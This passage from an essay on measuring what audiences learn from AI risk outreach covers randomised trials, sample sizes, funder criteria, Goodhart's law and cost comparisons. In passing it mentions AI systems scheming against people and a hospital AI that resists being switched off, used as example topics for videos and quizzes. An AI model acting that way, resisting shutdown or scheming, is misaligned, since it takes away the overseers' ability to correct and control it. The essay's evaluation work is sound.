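Courses are easier to randomise. If 200 people apply for 100 places, the organisers can draw lots, teach half now and the rest in three months, and test everyone just before the second group starts. The two groups should be equally keen because everyone in them applied, and everyone eventually gets a place. Applicants on the waiting list may read about AI while they wait, which would make the course look less effective. They may also put off reading because they expect to learn it all later, which would make the course look more effective.

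Organisers who choose the best 100 applicants instead of drawing lots lose the randomised comparison between people admitted and people turned away. They could keep most of it by admitting the 50 strongest outright and drawing lots among the next 100 for the other 50 places. The result would then apply to applicants near the borderline.

### How many people an experiment needs

An experiment with too few people can miss a real effect. Suppose 20 per cent of a control group can explain an argument, and the organisers want to know whether a video raises this to 25 per cent. They usually plan for 80 per cent power, meaning that if the video has this effect, they have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Testing at the 5 per cent level means that if the video has no effect, they have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it does.

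For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who answer correctly in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. With 0.20 and 0.25, the calculation is

*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 = about 1,090

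The organisers therefore need about 2,180 answers in all. If only half of the participants reply to a later survey, the organisers have to start with 4,360 participants.

| Correct in control group | Correct in video group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 20% | 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% | 22.5% | 4,200 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it, which is why paid participants are so convenient. If they all watch a video that teaches an idea to an extra 20 in every 100 viewers, 80 people per group are enough. In the library, the talk had the same effect on the people the invitation drew in, but the invitation changed attendance for only a quarter of members, so invited and uninvited members differed by 5 points. Detecting that difference would take about 900 replies from each group.

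The newsletter experiment would need many more replies. Suppose the announcement raised the share of subscribers who watched the video by 4 points, and 20 in every 100 of those extra viewers learned from it what instrumental convergence means. The share of subscribers who understood the term would then rise by only 0.8 points, from 15 to 15.8 per cent. To detect this, 80,000 Hours would need about 32,000 replies from each group, or 64,000 altogether. Few newsletters could get that many.

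A small team could instead pay 160 participants to watch a short video about one idea and answer two questions. At $5 each, that would cost $800 plus the website's fees. The study would show whether the video can teach the idea to people who watch it. If it can't, the team has no reason to pay for a larger study.

### Free choice

Defending their Los Angeles surveys, Falk and Needham objected that a contrived experiment may not suit people who learn by choice. Someone who picks a video out of curiosity may replay the difficult part, look something up and discuss it with other people, while a participant who watches because he is paid to may soon forget it. If curiosity is part of what makes the video work, an experiment that removes it doesn't measure the video's effect on people who choose to watch.

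This is a good objection to relying on paid participants alone but a weak one to random assignment, because an evaluator can randomly assign invitations and let people choose whether to attend. Nobody had to attend the library talk, and those who came could leave when they liked.

Even in a paid study, researchers can pay people for answering the questions whether or not they finish the video, and record when they stop watching. They can also ask people beforehand whether they would rather see a video about AI risk or one about volcanoes, then assign one at random. Suppose the AI risk video raises understanding by 10 points among people who preferred it, and by 25 among people who preferred the volcano video, because the second group knew less to begin with. The 10-point figure is the better guide to what the video does for its existing audience. The 25-point figure suggests how much its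 makers could gain by reaching people who would never have clicked on it, if they could keep them watching.

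## How funders judge outreach, and how measures get distorted

Few AI risk projects will test what their audience learns unless a funder asks for a test and pays for it. Several funders publish their criteria for applications, but these seldom include what the audience learns.

Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, has an open call titled *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*. It covers books, documentaries, podcasts and YouTube videos, as well as fellowships and conferences. The funder wants "thoughtful evidence-based discussion", and one of its examples is a documentary that presents arguments for and against the idea that AI systems might scheme against people. It will support projects that cover new ground or bring familiar material to new audiences. These are good standards for the content, but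 the call includes no measure of what audiences learn from it. One of the call's wider aims is to get more people to devote their careers to AI risk.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pays online creators to cover the subject. According to its *Digital Media Accelerator*, the institute looks for people who already have a following, have ideas for reaching new audiences and will keep returning to the topic. In September 2026 it gave priority to the industry's race to replace people, harmful incidents involving AI, and loss of control. The institute says public understanding remains limited, but creators could meet all of these criteria before anyone had watched their videos.

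The ARM Fund, whose team previously worked through the Long-Term Future Fund, makes grants to reduce the risks of AI. Its *Our grantmaking process* explains that one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers then score it too, and it needs an average of about 2.5 to 3 to be funded. The managers consider how the project is supposed to reduce risk, what the applicant has done before, and what the fund would learn from making the grant. They also practise "hits-based giving", accepting many failures for the sake of an occasional large success.

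The team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explanatory videos, when other funders doubted that such videos were worthwhile. It made the grant partly to find out whether they could have an impact. The ARM Fund now considers it one of the team's better grants and says Miles's work has reached hundreds of thousands of new people with accurate messages. But reach and accuracy don't show whether the videos had an impact. Testing a few hundred viewers would have given better evidence of that.

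Funders don't often calculate what their grants achieve per dollar, either. In a discussion of the *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, a fund representative guessed that its managers made explicit rough estimates for 5 to 20 per cent of grants. On Manifund, where individual donors choose what to support, AI safety videos have been among the most popular projects. Austin Chen wanted better estimates of their impact, so he and Abramovitch compared channels by quality-adjusted viewer minutes in *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*

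Some programmes choose people instead of projects. *Meet the fellows Frame Fellowship cohort 2.0* says the organisers picked 14 creators from hundreds of applicants, looking for qualities including communication skills, expertise, a distinctive style and earlier involvement in AI safety. Applicants can't show what audiences have learned from videos they haven't made yet, but a funder can ask how they will find out, or what viewers learned from their last video.

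### What grantees report

The AI Safety Atlas is an online textbook, and 80,000 Hours runs a website, a podcast and a careers service as well as its video channel. The table sorts some figures from AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* and from 80,000 Hours' (2025) review of 2023 to mid-2025.

| Published figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Atlas: more than 1,000 students | Reach |
| AI Safety Atlas: 7,300 independent readers a year | Reach, projected from current traffic |
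| AI Safety Atlas: more than 650 academic sources | The content of the book |
| 80,000 Hours: 6.6 million website visits in 2024 | Reach |
| 80,000 Hours: about 579,000 hours spent with its material in 2024 | Reach, in hours |
| 80,000 Hours: a usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7 for advice calls in 2024 | Self-report |
| 80,000 Hours: 142 people who found jobs or other openings in 2024 through its job board | Outcome, but some would have found one anyway |
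| 80,000 Hours: 24 placements since 2023 in which its headhunting made some difference | Outcome, with a judgement about the counterfactual |

The Atlas page calls its contents "measurable outcomes", but none of its figures measures a change in readers. Its best evidence is that university course organisers choose the book semester after semester. They have presumably looked at the alternatives, so their repeated choice is some evidence of its quality. Most of the students are in organised courses, so their teachers could ask them the same three questions on the first and last days at almost no cost.

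80,000 Hours reports more outcomes, partly because jobs are easier to count than ideas, but those outcomes come from its careers services, not its videos.

80,000 Hours' advertising shows how reach can mislead. Over two and a half years, the organisation spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, and the results met or exceeded its expectations on average. In the second quarter of 2025, it analysed their impact and concluded that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. It cut marketing from about $3 million in 2024 to about $1 million a year. Newsletter growth then slowed and website visits fell, so anyone judging the organisation by its reach would have thought it was getting worse. Its *Half-year update* attributes both changes mainly to the cuts.

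80,000 Hours published the conclusion of its analysis but not the details. It used "promising" to mean likely to do useful work, rather than likely to understand an argument. Still, it had spent millions before checking whether it was reaching the people it wanted to reach.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. The usual wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is a later paraphrase. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in 1976 that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more people will be tempted to corrupt that number, and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor.

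Suppose a funder notices that the videos people watch for longest also teach them the most, and starts paying creators by the minute watched. Some creators lengthen their introductions and save the most alarming scene for the end. Minutes watched go up but no longer indicate which videos teach well, as Goodhart's law predicts. The videos also explain their subject less well, which is the kind of damage Campbell warned about.

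One of Campbell's examples came from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas. Schools there hired a private contractor around 1970 to teach struggling pupils, and paid it according to their test scores. The contractor taught the pupils the answers to questions on the test.

Measures can also do harm when nobody cheats. *Assessing the Impact of UK Science and Discovery Centres* (2010), by the Association for Science and Discovery Centres, cites a 2008 report by Ofsted, which inspects schools in England. Ofsted reported that many teachers' worries about test and exam requirements were harming science lessons, particularly the teaching of scientific enquiry. The teachers were doing what the system rewarded, and pupils got less practice at investigating things for themselves.

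Viewer minutes have already influenced plans for AI risk videos. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed paying 20 creators to work full-time for three months. It justified this by saying that each dollar bought about 120 minutes of viewing, which it called "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". Creators who read the proposal can easily guess that their next funder will count viewer minutes.

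Replacing minutes watched with a test would help, but a test can be corrupted too, as it was in Texarkana. If a funder paid $10 for every viewer who could explain why a hospital's AI system might resist being switched off, creators would soon make videos about that exact example, and viewers could repeat the answer without understanding it. The evaluator should use examples that the creators haven't seen, and the funder shouldn't base payment on the score.

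### When money depends on the evidence

The American zoo study from 2007 found no overall change in visitors' scores on a ten-question test. Visitors were asked about their attitudes only as they left, and they rated their current attitudes more highly than the ones they remembered having on arrival. The zoos' association issued a press release about a "groundbreaking study". Cynthia Vernon, an investigator on the study and a vice president of the Monterey Bay Aquarium, said it "validates the idea that we are having a strong impact on our visitors".

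Marino and colleagues found the study's results on the websites of the Monterey Bay Aquarium, the Naples Zoo, the El Paso Zoo and many others. Their web search in May 2009 returned about 120 hits on the study, almost all favourable. Nobody had to lie for the coverage to be this one-sided, because zoos want visitors and donors, and so had good reason to repeat the encouraging result and little reason to mention the test.

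The study then appeared in a report for the British government. In 2007, a parliamentary committee had investigated whether the government should fund science centres, after two of the 18 centres built with lottery money from the Millennium Commission closed. The government hired a consultancy, Frontier Economics, to find out whether the centres were good value. *Assessing the impact of science centres in England* (2009) uses data from 39 of the 81 centres in the United Kingdom, close studies of five centres, and a review of programmes from four other science organisations.

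They could not answer the question because neither the centres nor the other programmes had enough evidence about long-term outcomes. Researchers would have had to follow people for years and account for their families and schooling, and Frontier Economics found no British study that had done this. Most studies reported attendance, and some recorded what visitors thought they had gained. The consultants' review of research from abroad repeated the zoo study's claim that visits led people to reconsider their role in conservation, but did not mention that test scores had not changed.

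The committee had said it expected the government to review the centres' long-term funding if independent research confirmed their contribution, so the centres had a lot to gain from favourable evidence. Their association responded to the consultants' report by proposing 16 indicators, 14 of which count people, schools or activities. The other two are the share of visitors who would recommend a visit and the sources of a centre's income.

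The Association for Science and Discovery Centres knew that headcounts were not enough, so it added cards on which visitors would say what they had gained. It had no extra money for the work, and it chose these self-reports over sending in assessors or analysing visitors' conversations. It also called for an independent national study that "proves once and for all" the centres' impacts. Researchers given that brief would be under pressure to find them. The *Centre for Life international science centre impact study* (2014) still described comprehensive data on the centres' contribution to public learning as limited.

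### Three ways to calculate a cost

Without outcome data, Frontier Economics compared programmes by cost, and which one looked cheaper depended on whether it measured cost per participant or per hour. STEM Ambassadors, which sends volunteers to talk to pupils about scientific careers, cost about £16 per participant. Researchers in Residence, which places research scientists in schools, cost £123. But pupils spent much longer with the researchers, so Researchers in Residence cost £6.50 per hour, while STEM Ambassadors cost between £8 and £10.70.

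The ranking can change again when funders measure learning instead of time. Suppose a funder spends $60,000 each on a video about AI risk and a series of evening workshops. The video reaches 300,000 people, but only 30,000 stay until the main explanation. An experiment shows that the video raised the share of those 30,000 who understand the explanation by 20 percentage points, or 6,000 people. Six months later the difference has shrunk to 4 points, or 1,200 people.

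The workshops reach 4,000 people, who practise explaining the idea to each other. Understanding is 50 points higher immediately afterwards and 40 points higher six months later.

| | Video | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| People reached | 300,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost per view or attendance | $0.20 | $15 |
| Additional people who understand straight afterwards | 6,000 | 2,000 |
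| Cost per additional person | $10 | $30 |
| Additional people who understand six months later | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Cost per additional person | $50 | $37.50 |

The video is 75 times as good as the workshops by cost per view and three times as good by cost per person who learned, but it is worse when learning is measured after six months. A funder who stopped at either of the first two calculations would choose the video.

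The final ranking depends heavily on how much people forget. In this example, a fifth of the video's effect lasts for six months. If more than about 27 per cent had lasted, the video would have ranked first. No one has published how much of the effect lasts for a real AI risk video, so nobody knows whether such videos exceed that threshold.

These are also average costs, and Frontier Economics warned that a funder deciding where to put more money needs to know the marginal cost, the cost of reaching additional people. If the video could reach another 300,000 similar viewers for $10,000 of advertising, it would give another 1,200 people a lasting understanding for about $8 each. Giving 1,200 more people that understanding through the workshops would cost $45,000 if the cost per person stayed the same.

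### Outreach aimed at a few people

Some funders would object that this comparison measures the wrong thing. Suppose three of the video's 300,000 viewers become AI safety researchers because of it, and one makes an important discovery. The video could be well worth $60,000 even if nobody else learned anything, and no average would show that. Hits-based giving relies on cases like this. 80,000 Hours also lists career changes first among the aims of its videos, followed by raising the status of certain ideas and motivating people to act.

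The objection holds for projects with these aims. If a video is meant to recruit researchers, its makers should measure recruitment, and a poor average score on a quiz shouldn't count heavily against it. But it doesn't follow that views are a better measure. The advertising that 80,000 Hours cut had reached a great many people, but not enough of the people it was meant to reach.

People who make this argument often support it with stories about individuals. For example, three of the people Abramovitch questioned for *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* said that Miles's videos had led them into the field. They may well be right. Their stories show that videos can have this effect, but are a poor guide to how often they do.

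Abramovitch met them at places where people interested in AI safety gather. Someone who watched every video and then went into unrelated work wouldn't have been there, and neither would someone the videos had put off. People interested in AI may also enter the field whatever they watch first. Without Miles's videos, one of the three might have read a book on the subject a year later and ended up in the same job.

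Several projects can also claim the same person. In a 2024 survey of people involved in effective altruism, the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to, 59 per cent named 80,000 Hours as important in getting them involved, but respondents could name other influences too. If a podcast, a book and a course each count the same person as a recruit, a funder who adds up their reports will count that person three times. The survey also missed people who had come across 80,000 Hours but never got involved in the movement.

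A recruitment project should record how many people it reached, how many took a first step such as applying for a course, and how many were working in the field a few years later. It should then estimate how many would have done so anyway. Career changes are too rare to show up in an experiment on ordinary viewers, but earlier steps are more common. A university society could invite a random half of 5,000 science students to a screening and count how many in each half applied to an AI safety course over the following year. If the invitation raised the share who applied from 1 to 2 per cent, the society would have a good chance of detecting the difference.

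Employers are another source, because they know who else applied. 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organisations that gave usable answers about candidate quality, about a fifth of the best candidates had come from the job board. An evaluator could also ask how much better each successful candidate was than the runner-up. If the two were equally good, the project has changed who has the job but not how well the work gets done. The answer is only an estimate of the project's effect, because the runner-up might have taken another job in the field.

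Political outreach needs different measures. A campaign can start by counting emails to politicians, but it also needs to know whether their offices noticed and whether the politicians changed their positions. To test this, the organisers could randomly choose 50 of 100 constituencies for a year of talks and advertising. A researcher who didn't know which ones were chosen could then record how all 100 representatives spoke and voted on AI. Voters' understanding probably still matters, because a voter who can explain why AI worries them is harder to dismiss than one who has only sent a ready-made email.

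### What each budget can measure

With about $1,000, a team can test one idea in one video or talk. It can run a small online experiment with 160 paid participants or telephone 50 audience members six months later, but not both. Either would show whether people can explain the idea at all. Someone outside the team should mark the answers.

An evaluator can run an experiment and a follow-up with $15,000, about what Aditya Mehta requested on Manifund to study viewers' understanding. Mehta budgeted $25 an hour for people to score material and $500 for each expert. The plan below uses those rates, and all its other figures are invented.

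| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 600 people, half of whom see the video, at $6 each | $3,600 |
| 450 of them answer again three months later, at $5 each | $2,250 |
| Fees to the recruitment website | $1,950 |
| Two people each spend 35 hours scoring written answers | $1,750 |
| Four experts, two of them sceptics, agree on the marking guide | $2,000 |
| An outside evaluator designs the study and analyses the results | $3,450 |
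| Total | $15,000 |

This would probably detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent straight after the video, or to about 32 per cent in the smaller follow-up. The team would still learn little about ordinary viewers, many of whom stop watching early.

With $250,000, a funder could give ten projects $15,000 each for a study like this, with a few questions in common, and spend the other $100,000 on an experiment with a real audience. The funder could offer a course to randomly chosen applicants, or send an exhibition to towns in a random order, and follow people for a year or more. Although $250,000 is a large sum for a single project, it is modest for the field. Rational Animations alone had received nearly $4.4 million in grants, according to *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, and 5 per cent of that would be about $220,000. Funders could also share the cost, as Frontier Economics suggested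 government departments might do for a long-term survey of young people.

The makers of a project should help choose what to test, because they know what they were trying to teach. An outside evaluator should write the final questions, mark the answers and analyse the results. The funder should pay the evaluator directly, so that the evaluator's next contract doesn't depend on pleasing the makers. Funders also have an interest in the result, because they don't want to learn that a grant they favoured achieved nothing. Publishing the questions, the marking guide and the answers, with names removed, would let outsiders check the work.

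### Stating the measure first and publishing the result

Before collecting any data, the evaluator should publish the main question, how the answers will be marked, when people will answer and how many will take part. Otherwise the evaluator can too easily choose the most flattering result later. If a video has no effect and an evaluator checks 20 unrelated measures at the 5 per cent level, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. If the American zoos had named the ten-question test as their main measure in advance, their press release would have had to begin by saying that scores had not changed.

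The evaluator should also publish the result if the project seems to have had no effect. Suppose a certain kind of video raises understanding from 20 to 25 per cent, and many teams test such videos with 100 people in each group. At that size, a rise has to be about 12 points to be statistically significant. If the teams publish only significant rises, every published rise will be more than twice the true one, and funders will pay for videos expecting larger gains than the videos can deliver.

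A disappointing result is useful to other creators, who can avoid an explanation that didn't work. But a team that expects to lose its funding over a null result has good reason not to publish it, or not to run the test. Funders can change this by making the last payment of each grant conditional on publishing the evaluation, whatever the result.
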